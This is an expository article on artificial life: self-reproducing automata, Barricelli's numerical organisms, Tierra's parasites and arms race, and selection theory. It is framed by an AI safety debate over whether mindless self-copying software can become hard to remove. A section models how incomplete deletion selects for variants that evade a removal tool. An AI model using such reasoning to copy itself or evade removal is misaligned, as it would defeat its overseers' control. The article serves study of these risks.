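# Artificial life and whether digital organisms must be human-like to be dangerous

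## What digital organisms are and what "human-like" means

Artificial life is the study of life-like processes by building them in software, hardware or chemistry. Some researchers in the field work with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete with each other for memory and processor time. Biologists use them to observe rapid evolution under controlled conditions. Digital organisms are also used as evidence in an AI safety debate about whether software must think or want as people do before it can cause harm that is hard to stop.

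In Tierra, a digital world that the biologist Thomas Ray built for self-copying programs, flipping one bit in an 80-instruction program can produce a descendant of 45 instructions. The descendant has lost its copying code and reproduces by running a neighbour's. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) calls such programs parasites. Nobody wrote this one, and nothing in its code amounts to a goal or an understanding of what a neighbour is. Whether that matters for safety depends on which sense of "human-like" is meant and how bad the harm has to be before it counts.

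### Where the field came from

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. This is hard because the builder seems to need the whole plan of its product and some tools besides, which would make it the more complicated of the two. He gave an answer in lectures from 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which his colleague Arthur Burks edited. In his design, machine A builds whatever a coded description specifies, machine B copies descriptions, and controller C directs them both. C has B copy the description twice, has A build a new machine from one copy, attaches the other copy to that machine and releases them together. When A, B and C are given a description of themselves, they produce another A, B and C with its own description attached, although none of the three can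 reproduce alone.

Von Neumann then added a part D to his design of girders and switches. D could be any machine and plays no role in the copying. A random change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile, but a change to the description of D is a heritable mutation, because the offspring has an altered D and passes the alteration on.

He also suspected that a machine needed some minimum number of parts to make machines more complicated than itself, and that with fewer it could only make simpler ones. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions, but admitted that it depended on what counted as a part. Ray's first program has only 80 instructions, but how small a self-copying program can be depends partly on how much its environment provides. Tierra's operating system allocates memory and processor time, and a single instruction in its language can do a lot of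 work.

Von Neumann died in 1957 without running his design on a computer. By then Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian mathematician, had been running evolution experiments on one for years. His first logbook entry at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton is dated March 3, 1953, according to Nautilus' *Meet the Father of Digital Life* (2014).

Barricelli's world was a row of squares, 512 of them in the Princeton runs, some holding whole numbers. Fixed rules generated each new row beneath the last. According to *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (Barricelli, 1962), a number n moves n squares, to the right if it is positive and to the left if it is negative. If it lands beneath a different number m, a second n appears m squares from where the first one started. For example, a 5 with a −3 five squares to its right moves to the square under the −3, and another 5 appears three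 squares to the left of the starting point. A number with no others around it moves but does not multiply. When two different numbers collide, the rules can put a new number in the square, which serves as a mutation. These rules produced patterns that reproduced as wholes, which Barricelli called symbioorganisms.

Some of them were parasites. The pattern (1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 0) lost its numbers one by one when it stood alone, but next to the pattern (1, −1) it reproduced normally while (1, −1) slowly disappeared. Barricelli counted parasitism among the main difficulties of his experiments, since a run often ended with a parasite wiping out its host and then dying out too. In other runs, one primitive variety filled the whole row within a few hundred generations, which stopped the collisions that produced new mutations, so nothing further could change. Nautilus reports that for the 1954 runs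 he capped the fastest-multiplying numbers at one copy per generation and applied different rules in different regions.

Barricelli's 1954 paper, published in English in 2026 as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, concludes that Darwin's principle is purely statistical, so it may apply to anything that reproduces and undergoes hereditary change, including numbers. But it also concludes that the principle alone does not explain how an evolutionary process like the biological one gets started. Numbers can copy and mutate indefinitely without becoming anything more than numbers. Barricelli thought symbiosis was also needed, with separate replicators joining into larger ones. Whether or not he was right about symbiosis, his conclusion matters for safety because selection can operate without a mind but may still produce nothing of interest. Few people followed up on his work at the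 time, but Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) took up his experiments again at a workshop in Copenhagen that year.

According to *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015), most researchers who simulated evolution on computers from the mid-1950s to the mid-1980s wanted a tool for optimisation. The older ambition returned with a workshop that the computer scientist Christopher Langton organised at Los Alamos in September 1987. In *Artificial Life*, Langton argued that biology cannot easily tell what is essential to life from what merely happened on Earth, because it has only one example to study. He proposed building others. He also distinguished the new field from artificial intelligence, which had mostly sought intelligent solutions, whereas artificial life studied how a system behaved as it ran, whatever the outcome.

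### Genome, mutation, fitness

Researchers describe digital organisms with terms from biology, but give them narrower meanings. A digital organism's genome is the sequence of instructions that makes up the program. In Avida, the most widely used platform for this research, the program copies its genome one instruction at a time into a new section of memory, as *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* describes. A mutation occurs when a randomly chosen instruction occasionally replaces the correct one in the copy. According to *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, some mutations have no effect, most of the rest slow or stop the copying, and occasionally one speeds it up.

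All this usually happens inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Its programs cannot run outside it because they are written in a language that only the simulated processor can execute.

Fitness is the expected number of surviving copies that a program leaves in its environment. Researchers may measure it as offspring per unit of time, relative to the ancestor, as *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* does. Fitness depends on the environment. Barricelli's parasite, for example, had high fitness beside its host but none by itself. A program can sometimes become fitter by becoming shorter, because there is less of it to copy, so higher fitness doesn't always mean greater sophistication.

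Researchers disagree about whether digital organisms are alive. Barricelli said flatly that his were not. Ray was willing to call a system living if it copied itself and was capable of open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new kinds of organism or behaviour. Whether the organisms count as alive matters little for safety, but whether the selection is real does matter. The philosopher Robert Pennock, a member of the Avida team, told Discover (2005) that Avida "is not a simulation of evolution; it is an instance of it." The selection is real because some programs actually make more copies of themselves than their rivals do.

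### Being copied and copying oneself

Much of what computer scientists call evolution involves no self-copying. To design a better wing, for example, an engineer can represent each candidate as a list of measurements. A simulator scores every list, discards the worst, copies the others with small random changes, and repeats. The lists themselves do nothing, and the experimenter writes the scoring rule, called a fitness function, that determines which ones get copied. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a similar way to teach a machine, by changing its program and having a human experimenter judge the results.

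Ray wanted to avoid this. He argued that if the simulator does the copying, it must also do the selecting, by criteria fixed in advance. In Tierra, each program carries its own copying procedure and there is no score, so programs that leave more copies become more common, however they do it. Avida lies in between. Its programs copy themselves, but the experimenter can reward chosen calculations with extra processor time. Even then, the experimenter does not set the rate of reproduction. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* points out that this rate results from running the genome in its environment.

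When organisms are selected by a score, the usual problem is a misspecified fitness function, which can rise without the experimenter getting what he wanted, and the remedy is to write a better one. Without a score, he can only change the organisms' world, as Barricelli did with his caps and regions. In either case he can switch off the computer, so self-copying becomes a different kind of problem only when the copies can reach machines he does not control.

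### Three meanings of "human-like"

"Human-like" can refer to a system's abilities, its motives or its origin. A system with human-level intelligence can do roughly the range of mental work that a person can, about as well. Human-style motives are states such as wanting, fearing and intending, where a system acts to bring about an outcome because that outcome is in some sense its goal. For a language model, human origin means that it learned from text people wrote.

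A system may have one of these without the others. A dog fears the vet, but it can't match a person at arithmetic and has learned nothing from human writing. A small language model may have learned everything from human writing and still fail at tasks a child can manage. A machine could conceivably match a good engineer and not care whether anyone switched it off. Whether present language models have motives is disputed, and their origin makes the question harder to settle because human writing is full of people wanting things. A model trained on it will produce sentences about wanting whether or not it has motives.

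Each meaning of "human-like" goes with a different argument that software is safe. The first is that simple software is too stupid to be dangerous. The second is that software has no desire to survive, and so will not act as if it had one. The third is that any self-preserving behaviour in a chatbot is copied from human writing, and that software that had not learned from human writing would be free of it. Ray's programs are not human-like in any of these senses. Ray wrote the first of them himself, but he gave it no function beyond copying itself. If such programs nonetheless evolve to exploit one another, the second and third arguments are weaker than they seem. The first is stronger, because living off another 80-instruction program is much easier than evading a person who is trying to delete you.

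Ordinary language can make digital organisms sound more human-like than they are. Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), a university magazine article, introduced Tierra's programs as "freeloaders" and "sticky-fingered cheaters", and Ray himself wrote of cheating and sociality. These words are shorthand for which programs gain copies at the expense of others. Barricelli saw this problem early and asked his readers to treat his borrowed terms as names for mathematical concepts. Langton made the related point that a system of many simple parts can seem centrally controlled when it isn't.

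### Three grades of harm

The mildest safety problem is an experiment that defeats its own purpose. Parasites ended Barricelli's runs, for example, but the harm was limited to some lost computer time.

Digital organisms could also become software that is costly and hard to remove. Ray warned that evolution in the machine code of real computers might lead to viruses or worms that would be "difficult to eradicate", because their genomes would keep changing. Anyone who removes unwanted software has to recognise it first, and a changing population offers no fixed pattern to look for. Ray therefore confined his programs to a virtual machine, where they posed no more threat than a word-processor file. Ars Electronica describes the arrangement as "effectively a containment facility." However, Ray also thought that real machine languages might not support much evolution, because they are so brittle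 that almost any random change breaks the program. He observed that the viruses and worms of his day copied themselves but did not evolve.

The gravest grade is catastrophe: deaths on a very large scale, or a lasting loss of people's control over the systems they depend on.

Evidence for one grade is not automatically evidence for the next. The fact that a parasite can wreck a row of 512 numbers is no evidence that it could spread on other people's computers. There it would need to run on real processors, survive mutation in a language nobody designed for evolution, and spread faster than the owners could remove it. To cause a catastrophe, software would have to damage something people cannot do without, faster than they could repair or replace it. Plenty of software could be hard to remove without coming near that level of harm. A system might also be catastrophic without meeting the earlier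 grades, since it could do that much harm without ever copying itself. Research on digital organisms would tell us little about such a system.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use theory to work out what follows if programs copy themselves, differ in heritable ways and cannot all survive, but not to determine whether a particular piece of software meets those conditions. Experiments in laboratory worlds such as Tierra and Avida can show that a behaviour arises with no mind behind it, and researchers can isolate causes well by rerunning them with one thing changed. However, people made these worlds hospitable to evolution, which is a reason for caution in applying the results elsewhere. Experiments that begin with random code test whether anyone has to write the first self-copying program.

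Researchers have described digital organisms evolving ways around their tests. These anecdotes show that this happens even to competent researchers, but not how often, because researchers rarely write up runs that went as planned. Long-run measurements address a separate worry, which is whether digital evolution keeps producing new behavior. Taylor and colleagues observe that many digital worlds produce a burst of interesting activity and then settle down, which is less alarming than if they kept producing new behavior.

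Viruses and worms on real computers are the most direct evidence about software that is hard to remove, but because people wrote them, they are weaker evidence of what selection could do unaided. Tests of language-model agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act as well as write, can show whether current systems can copy or modify themselves. These agents are built from human text and are far more capable than anything in Tierra, so a positive result would not show that selection alone could produce the same behaviour. No one has observed digital organisms causing a catastrophe, so participants in the 2026 dispute over whether selection by itself makes software dangerous have to argue from less severe cases.

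## Theory: what selection does to programs that copy themselves

The argument that mindless software could become hard to remove rests on the theory of natural selection. Most of that theory is about animals and plants, but biologists have stated it in terms general enough to cover programs.

### Lewontin's conditions

A population evolves by natural selection if it meets three conditions, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Its members differ from one another, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and prolific parents tend to have prolific offspring. A population of programs meets these conditions if its programs contain different instructions, some of these differences change how many copies a program leaves, and the copies inherit them.

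Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't require a mind, a body or any particular material. He didn't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on by genes, custom or a copy command. He also left out the struggle over scarce resources that Darwin had stressed. If one of two bacterial strains divides faster than the other, selection occurs even when both have more broth than they can use. A program can therefore become more common than its rivals without harming them.

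A program can outcompete another without leaving more offspring, as long as it leaves them sooner. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) imagines two types of individual that always split in two, one every day and the other every two days. Every individual leaves two offspring, but after ten days a founder of the fast type has 1,024 descendants and a founder of the slow type has 32. Programs differ mainly in how quickly they finish a copy, so the number of copies per hour is a better guide to which will spread than the number per lifetime.

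Biologists have observed selection acting on molecules that are much simpler than a bacterium, are not alive by most definitions, and cannot want anything. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme occasionally made mistakes, and under some conditions the resulting mutants were copied faster than the original and came to dominate the mixture.

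### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions do not show how much a population will change. For that, biologists can use an equation that George Price, an American population geneticist, published in 1970. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives this version:

W ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The small letters describe individuals and the capitals describe the population:

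- z is a number that measures some feature of an individual, such as the length of a program.
- w is the number of offspring that the individual leaves.
- W is the average of w over all the parents.
- ΔZ is the change in the average of z from the parents to the offspring.
- Δz is the difference between one parent's z and the average z of its own offspring.
- E means the average over all the parents.
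- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z: the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive if individuals with a high z leave more offspring than the rest, and negative if they leave fewer.

In a population of four programs, two are 80 instructions long and leave one copy each, and two are 60 instructions long and leave three copies each. The parents then disappear. The parents' average length is 70, and their average number of copies is 2. The average of w times z is (80 + 80 + 180 + 180) / 4 = 130, so the covariance is 130 − (2 × 70) = −10. If every copy is exact, Δz is zero for every parent, and so is the last term. That leaves 2 × ΔZ = −10, so the average length falls by 5 even though no program changed its length. Counting the offspring gives the same answer, because two programs of 80 instructions and six of 60 have an average length of 65.

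If the copying routine is faulty and adds five instructions to every copy, the covariance is still −10, but E(w Δz) becomes 2 × 5 = 10, and the two terms cancel. The offspring are two programs of 85 instructions and six of 65. Their average length is 70, the same as their parents', even though short programs still leave more copies and copies still resemble their parents. Godfrey-Smith uses cases of this kind to show that Lewontin's conditions do not guarantee change, because a bias in inheritance can cancel the effect of selection.

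The equation is true by definition. *Price's equation made clear* explains that it comes from rearranging notation and not from any physical law, so it does not predict anything by itself. Making a prediction requires finding out how many copies each program will leave, which depends on the environment. The equation is still useful for the AI safety question because it shows that whether a feature spreads through selection depends on how closely it correlates with leaving more copies. It has no term for whether the feature is harmful or whether anyone intended it.

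### Why copying invites parasites

A program that copies itself one instruction at a time takes longer to reproduce if it has more instructions. If copying takes up nearly all of its processor time, a program of 45 instructions can finish about 1.8 copies in the time a program of 80 takes to finish one. Any instruction a program can do without therefore slows its reproduction. This includes the copying routine if the program can use a neighbour's, which is how Ray's 45-instruction parasite saved time on every copy. Such a parasite still meets Lewontin's conditions, because its offspring inherit the loss of the routine.

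In *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, Solé, Kempes and colleagues (2024) calculate that the minimum power an organism needs to copy its genome rises in proportion to the genome's length and the speed of copying. For a typical bacterium, however, this minimum is a minute fraction of the energy the cell uses, and the cell also has to feed, grow and repair itself. A program in a world like Tierra does little except copy, so nearly all the time it saves by being shorter can go into making more copies. Spiegelman's RNA was in a similar position, and it relied entirely on the experimenters for the enzyme that copied it.

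A parasite's advantage depends on how common its hosts are. Suppose that each time a parasite tries to reproduce, it looks for a copying routine in one place chosen at random, and fails if it doesn't find one. If hosts fill a fraction h of the places, the parasite makes about 1.8 × h copies for each copy a host makes. They reproduce at the same rate when h is 45/80, or 56%. Above that fraction, parasites increase faster than hosts, and below it, so many parasites fail to reproduce that their share of the population falls. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because the fitness of a type depends on how common it is.

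At 56% the population stops changing, and the covariance between parasitism and the number of copies is zero. The ability to find a host still matters as much as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes natural populations that selection holds at such a balance, so a stable mixture of types doesn't mean that selection has stopped.

This calculation leaves out the harm that parasites do to hosts. If parasites take processor time or memory from their hosts, the host population can fall well below the balance point before the parasites start to decline. Sometimes both die out, as they did in many of Barricelli's runs. Nothing in the process prevents this. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* explains that local and short-term advantage drives the change, without foresight. A parasite that spared its host for the sake of later generations would immediately be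 outcompeted by one that didn't.

Dependence on hosts therefore limits parasites, but less so when people keep replacing the hosts. Software that spreads across other people's computers uses up the vulnerable machines, but their owners then buy new ones.

### How long a genome can be

Copying errors supply the variation that selection needs, but too many of them destroy whatever selection has preserved. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out where the limit lies. In the simplest version of his argument, one sequence reproduces faster than all others, and all its mutants reproduce at the same lower rate. Let u be the chance of an error each time the program copies an instruction, L the number of instructions, and s the number of times faster the best sequence reproduces than its mutants. A copy contains no errors with probability (1 − u) multiplied by itself L times, which is close to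 e^(−uL) when u is small. The best sequence can hold its place only if its advantage makes up for the copies it loses to error, so s × e^(−uL) must be greater than 1. Rearranging this gives the maximum length:

L ≈ ln(s) / u

With an error rate of 1% and a best sequence that reproduces twice as fast as its mutants, the limit is 0.69 / 0.01, or about 69 instructions. Ray's 80-instruction program could not persist under those conditions, because its mutants would crowd it out. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* gives a limit of 100 units for the same error rate, which corresponds to an advantage of about 2.7. A larger advantage raises the limit only slowly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of s. Raising s from 2 to 20 lifts the limit from 69 to about 300, whereas cutting the error rate to a tenth lifts it to 690.

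The first living things faced a serious problem, which *Hypercycle* describes as Eigen's paradox. Accurate copying needs elaborate machinery, a genome must be long to encode that machinery, and a long genome needs accurate copying. Programs avoid the paradox because the computer copies them accurately, using machinery that no program has to encode in its own genome. Researchers who build digital worlds therefore have to add copying errors deliberately.

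Ordinary computers have the opposite problem, because they copy programs so accurately that selection has hardly any variation to act on. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich count most computer viruses as only marginal cases of natural selection for this reason.

The formula also depends on Eigen's simple fitness model, in which every mutant can still reproduce. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* calls this model unrealistic because it excludes lethal mutations, and notes that both the position of the threshold and its existence depend on the fitness model chosen. In real machine code, which Ray thought brittle, most mutants are broken copies that cannot crowd out the original. The original can therefore persist for a long time without evolving, as long as it leaves at least one perfect copy of itself on average.

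### When removal is incomplete

Deleting a program affects which variants survive, and so it can act as selection. Suppose that someone is trying to clear a self-copying program off a network with a tool that misses some copies. Variant A doubles in each round, and the tool then deletes 90% of its copies, so its numbers multiply by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Variant B is a slower copier and multiplies by only 1.8. But the tool is worse at recognising it and deletes 40%, so its numbers multiply by 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08. The network starts with a million copies of A and one of B. These are the expected numbers, meaning the averages over many runs:

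| Round | Copies of A | Copies of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Without the tool, nine rounds of copying would have produced 512 million copies of A and about 200 of B, increasing A's lead from a million to one to 2.6 million to one. With the tool running, B ends up ahead although it copies more slowly. B evades the tool without planning to, perhaps because a chance mutation changed the stretch of code that the tool looks for.

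Over the nine rounds, the total falls from a million to two or three, so the person running the tool would have reason to be pleased. B then doubles about every nine rounds and reaches a million after about 180. By then, every copy on the network is of the kind the tool is bad at finding.

B's success depends on the tool treating the two variants differently. If the tool deleted 90% of both, B's numbers would be multiplied by 0.18 each round, and A would keep its lead while both disappeared. B grows only if the tool deletes less than 44% of its copies, so a tool that caught 45% would slowly eliminate it. But someone would first have to notice B, which has very few copies for dozens of rounds.

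A real case with some of the same features comes from Spiegelman's experiments, in which one mutant RNA resisted a chemical that inhibits copying. Lewontin reports that with the inhibitor in the flask, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the resistant one took 2.0, so the ratio of resistant to original RNA would grow about 1,400-fold in 41 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the resistant RNA, unlike B, had no offsetting disadvantage.

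Chance makes the outcome less certain than the table suggests. Suppose each B stays where it is and has an 80% chance of making one new copy in a round, after which the tool has a 40% chance of catching each B present. These rules give the same average growth of 1.08. A single B then has a 21% chance of dying out in the first round and about a 72% chance of dying out eventually. After nine rounds, the average across all runs is 2 Bs, but about 60% of runs have none left and the others have about five on average. A fitter variant may therefore easily be lost while it is rare. If the network had started with ten Bs, they would all have died out in only about 4% of runs.

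B also has to exist before it can spread. If the tool deletes every copy of A before a B arises, there is nothing left to select. Fast but incomplete removal can have much the same effect. In the example, the million copies of A make only about 1.25 million more before they die out. If one copy in ten million happened to be a B, the chance of even one appearing would be about one in eight. Had the cleaning started three rounds later, A would have made 17 million new copies, and the chance would have been about four in five. *Evolution and Natural Selection* uses the evolution of the eye to illustrate the general point that a mutation that completes something useful becomes more likely as selection multiplies the organisms in which it could occur. Preventing a resistant variant therefore depends on limiting the total number of copies ever made, as well as the number left at the end.

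### More and less Darwinian populations

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, which limits how much we can infer about a population that meets them. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Some populations are clear or "paradigm" cases of evolution by natural selection, others are marginal, and many lie in between. He compares them on several scales, including how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' features, how far an individual's success depends on its own features rather than on luck or location, and how smooth the fitness landscape is. In a smooth landscape, a small change in features usually makes only a small change in fitness.

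According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, adaptation can fail on any of these scales. If inheritance is too unreliable, errors destroy what selection has preserved, as in Eigen's calculation. If success depends mostly on circumstance, the population's make-up drifts at random. If the fitness landscape is rugged, small changes raise or lower fitness unpredictably, and a population cannot improve step by step.

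The scales separate kinds of software that Lewontin's conditions would group together. A digital world whose instruction set tolerates mutation can come close to a paradigm case. Ordinary machine code has nearly perfect inheritance but a very rugged fitness landscape. Commercial software is further from the paradigm for a different reason. Boudry and Friederich note that engineers make large changes on purpose and borrow improvements from unrelated products, so small changes have no clear line of descent along which to accumulate.

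Lewontin's conditions do not distinguish between natural and artificial selection either. A kennel where a breeder keeps only the gentlest dogs meets them all, and the dogs become gentler. So the fact that a population evolves does not show which features will spread. Boudry and Friederich build on this to argue that AI systems have so far been more like domesticated animals than wild ones. In the removal example, however, nobody chose B, and the person running the tool was trying to get rid of it.

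Before examining a real program's copies to see whether it meets Lewontin's conditions, someone has to decide which copies belong to the same population. The conditions include no rule for this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists that omission among the criticisms of them. It is a practical problem for software because copies on two networks that never exchange anything are not competing.

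The speed of the process is just as uncertain. The 180 rounds that B needs to reach a million would take three minutes if each round lasted a second, and fifteen years if each lasted a month. The chance that a copy of A is a B was also an invented number. Only observation or experiment can supply the real values.

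## Tierra: evolution with no goal set by the experimenter

Thomas Ray was an ecologist at the University of Delaware who had done his fieldwork in the rain forests of Costa Rica. He wrote Tierra to see what natural selection would do to programs that nobody scored, and first ran it in his bedroom on the night of 3 January 1990. According to Steven Levy's *Artificial Life: The Quest for a New Creation* (1992), researchers at Los Alamos had told Ray to expect years of work because mutations would break his programs. He had written a single self-copying program to test the simulator and assumed he would have to write others before anything evolved, but parasites appeared in that first run.

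### The soup and its rules

Tierra's programs occupy a block of memory that Ray called the soup. In most of the runs that *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes, the soup had room for about 60,000 instructions. Each program owns the stretch of memory it was born in and can claim a second stretch for its offspring. Only the owner can write to either stretch, but any program can read or run the instructions there.

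Every program has its own simulated processor, with a few registers that each hold one number and an instruction pointer that marks the next instruction to run. The real computer runs these processors in turn, each for a short slice of time. Ray could choose how the slice depended on a program's length. If all slices are equal, short programs have an advantage because they finish copying themselves in fewer turns. If the slice is proportional to length, neither short nor long programs have a built-in advantage.

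When the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom. A program moves up one place when it makes an error, and can move down one by correctly executing either of two difficult instructions. Faulty programs therefore tend to die young, and other programs generally become more likely to die as they age. The reaper frees a dead program's memory but does not wipe it, so the code stays in the soup until something overwrites it.

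Ray added errors in three ways. Random bits in the soup flip at a rate of about one per 10,000 instructions executed. Copying also flips about one bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, which alters roughly 3% to 8% of the copies of an 80-instruction program. Instructions also occasionally give a slightly wrong result, so an instruction to add one may add two or nothing.

Since random changes nearly always break ordinary machine code, Ray designed a language that would tolerate them. It has 32 instructions, one for each possible pattern of five bits, so a flipped bit always turns one valid instruction into another. He also replaced numerical addresses with templates. A jump in ordinary machine code gives the exact location to jump to, but a jump in Tierra is followed by a template, which is a short pattern made of two kinds of instruction that do nothing when they run, written here as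 0 and 1. The system searches the soup in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, with 1 for every 0 and 0 for every 1, and continues from there. For example, a jump followed by 0001 leads to the nearest 1110. If there isn't one within a set distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the system ignores the jump and records an error.

Ray took this idea from biology, where a protein binds to whatever has a matching surface, regardless of location. The search can continue past the edge of the program that started it, so a jump can end in a neighbour's code.

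### How the ancestor copies itself

Ray called his hand-written program the ancestor. It has 80 instructions, numbered 0 to 79, and 48 of them are 0s and 1s that serve as labels or references to labels.

| Instructions | What they do |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Label 1111, the beginning of the program |
| 4–22 | Measure the program's length |
| 23–26 | Label 1101, the start of the reproduction loop |
| 27–38 | Claim memory, call the copying routine, release the offspring and repeat |
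| 40–43 | Label 1100, the start of the copying routine |
| 44–74 | The copying routine |
| 75–78 | Label 1110, the end of the program |

Instructions 39 and 79 are spacers that keep one label from running into the next.

The ancestor begins by measuring its own length. It searches backwards for the label 1111 and stores the address of instruction 0. Then it searches forwards for the label 1110 and gets the address just past it, 79. It adds one to include the final spacer and subtracts the starting address, which gives a length of 80.

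Next it claims enough free memory for 80 instructions and calls the copying routine by searching for 1100. The routine copies one instruction into the new memory and subtracts one from the count of instructions left to copy. If the count isn't zero, it moves on to the next instruction and repeats. Each pass takes ten steps, so copying accounts for nearly all of the 839 steps in the first reproduction.

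When the count reaches zero, the pointer returns to the main program, which executes an instruction called "divide". The offspring then gets its own processor, and the parent can no longer write to the offspring. The parent keeps its measurements and immediately starts the next copy, which takes 813 steps. A soup that starts with one ancestor fills with about 375 programs by the time the system has executed some 400,000 instructions.

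### How one flipped bit makes a parasite

Instruction 42 is the third symbol in the copying routine's label, 1100. If its last bit flips, the 0 becomes a 1 and the label reads 1110, the pattern that marks the end of the program.

When a program with this mutation measures itself, its forward search reaches the false end marker first and returns the address 44 instead of 79. Adding one and subtracting the starting address gives a length of 45.

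The program then allocates memory for 45 instructions and calls the copying routine. Its own routine is still there, but the flip has destroyed the label that the call looks for, so the search continues into the surrounding soup. If an ordinary program is within range, the pointer enters that program's copying routine. The registers still hold the mutant's own address and the length 45, so the neighbour's routine copies instructions 0 to 44 of the mutant and stops.

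Ray named the offspring 45aaa. The number is the program's length, and the letters show the order in which programs of that length appeared. 45aaa can measure itself, claim memory and divide, but it has no copying routine. The false end marker is now a true one because only one instruction follows it, so 45aaa measures itself correctly and its offspring are also 45 instructions long. Like its parent, it reproduces by running a neighbour's copying routine, so it cannot reproduce in a soup that contains only 45aaa programs.

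The parasite runs the host's instructions using its own processor time and cannot overwrite them, so it doesn't slow the host's copying. It harms the host only by filling the available memory faster, because it has less to copy.

Ray ran hosts and parasites together with mutation switched off, so that neither could evolve. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within range. Their calls failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and they died, after which the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey. This is the frequency-dependent selection that theory predicts, and Standish, in *Tierra's missing neutrality*, gives the same explanation for the balance between hosts and parasites in later runs.

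Parasites also affected which hosts survived. Ray started one soup with hosts of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest lengths remained. When he repeated the run with the parasite 45aaa added, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's. He thought the parasite held back the most successful hosts, which would otherwise have crowded out the others.

### The arms race

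With mutation switched on, the hosts changed too. Programs of 79 instructions dominated some runs for long periods, during which parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. Ray tested one of these programs, 79aab, by placing the parasite 45aaa between two copies of it. The parasite reproduced a little and soon disappeared, although it could coexist indefinitely with the ancestor.

Ray's papers do not explain how the resistance worked. In Levy's account, a parasite that used a resistant host's routine lost the record of its own location and length, so it could not make another copy. The host lost its record as well, but it measured itself again after each copy. The extra measuring took processor time, but less than the host had been losing to parasites.

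Parasites of 51 instructions sometimes overcame the host's resistance. Ray found that one of them, 51aao, could coexist with the host 79aab. 51aao was a direct descendant of 45aaa, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of instruction 39. Ray also tested the 14 earlier programs of the same length, and none could invade. Levy reports that the successful parasites had regained the ability to measure themselves, which the host had made them lose.

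Then some hosts began to gain from parasites. The program 80gai is as long as the ancestor but differs from it in 19 instructions. When a parasite calls its copying routine, the routine makes the copy but then sends the pointer to 80gai's reproduction code instead of back to the parasite. That code measures 80gai again and puts its location and length into the registers of the parasite's processor, which from then on makes copies of 80gai. Ray called such programs hyper-parasites, and they drove the parasites to extinction.

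The soup was now full of closely related programs, and among them evolved a new kind, which Ray called social, that could reproduce only in groups. One of these, 61acg, is 24% shorter than the ancestor, partly because its labels have three symbols instead of four. To measure itself again, it jumps to a label at the end of its code, not the beginning. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the jump lands at the end of that neighbour, and the pointer runs on into the beginning of 61acg. Without such a neighbour, the procedure fails.

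A 27-instruction program, 27aab, exploited this arrangement. When it lay between two social programs, it caught the pointer passing from one to the other and loaded its own location and length into the registers. Ray called it a cheater. He told Levy he had not expected parasites to return after the hyper-parasites eliminated them at around 550 million instructions, because the defence had seemed "ironclad". The whole arms race took about a billion instructions.

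Levy reports that later runs differed in some respects but that parasites and an arms race kept appearing. Ray (1995), in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, followed another run for a billion instructions and identified ten programs that had each at some point made up at least a fifth of the population. Nine of them were parasites. Parasites vanished from this run several times and then returned. Ray attributed this to hosts evolving defences that parasites later breached, or that the hosts lost while no parasites were present. If he was right about the second cause, a successful defence can lead to its own loss, because selection stops maintaining it once the parasites are gone.

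### What "cheat" means for a program of 27 instructions

The program 27aab is a cheat in the sense that it gains copies at the expense of programs that reproduce jointly. Unlike a person who cheats at cards, it does not know any rules or intend to gain by breaking them. It has no record of what its neighbours normally do and no instruction that checks whether they are cooperating. It became common because programs with its particular sequence of instructions, in that position, got their neighbours' processors to copy them.

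Psychological words can also lead to mistakes about how a program works. Levy writes that hyper-parasites examined themselves to see whether parasites were present, and attacked if they detected one. In Ray's description, the hyper-parasite measures itself after every copy without checking for parasites. If a parasite's processor happens to be running the code, that processor ends up with the wrong measurements. A program that detected parasites could behave differently when there were none, and hiding the parasite might disarm it. Neither is true of 80gai, which runs the same instructions whether or not a parasite is present.

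Researchers have used this kind of language too. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from people in the field, describes cheaters as exploiting the "implicit trust" between social creatures. This trust is a jump that does not check whose code it lands in. Ray writes that a parasite calls a host's routine with the "expectation" of getting control back, which means only that the parasite's next instructions are useless if it doesn't.

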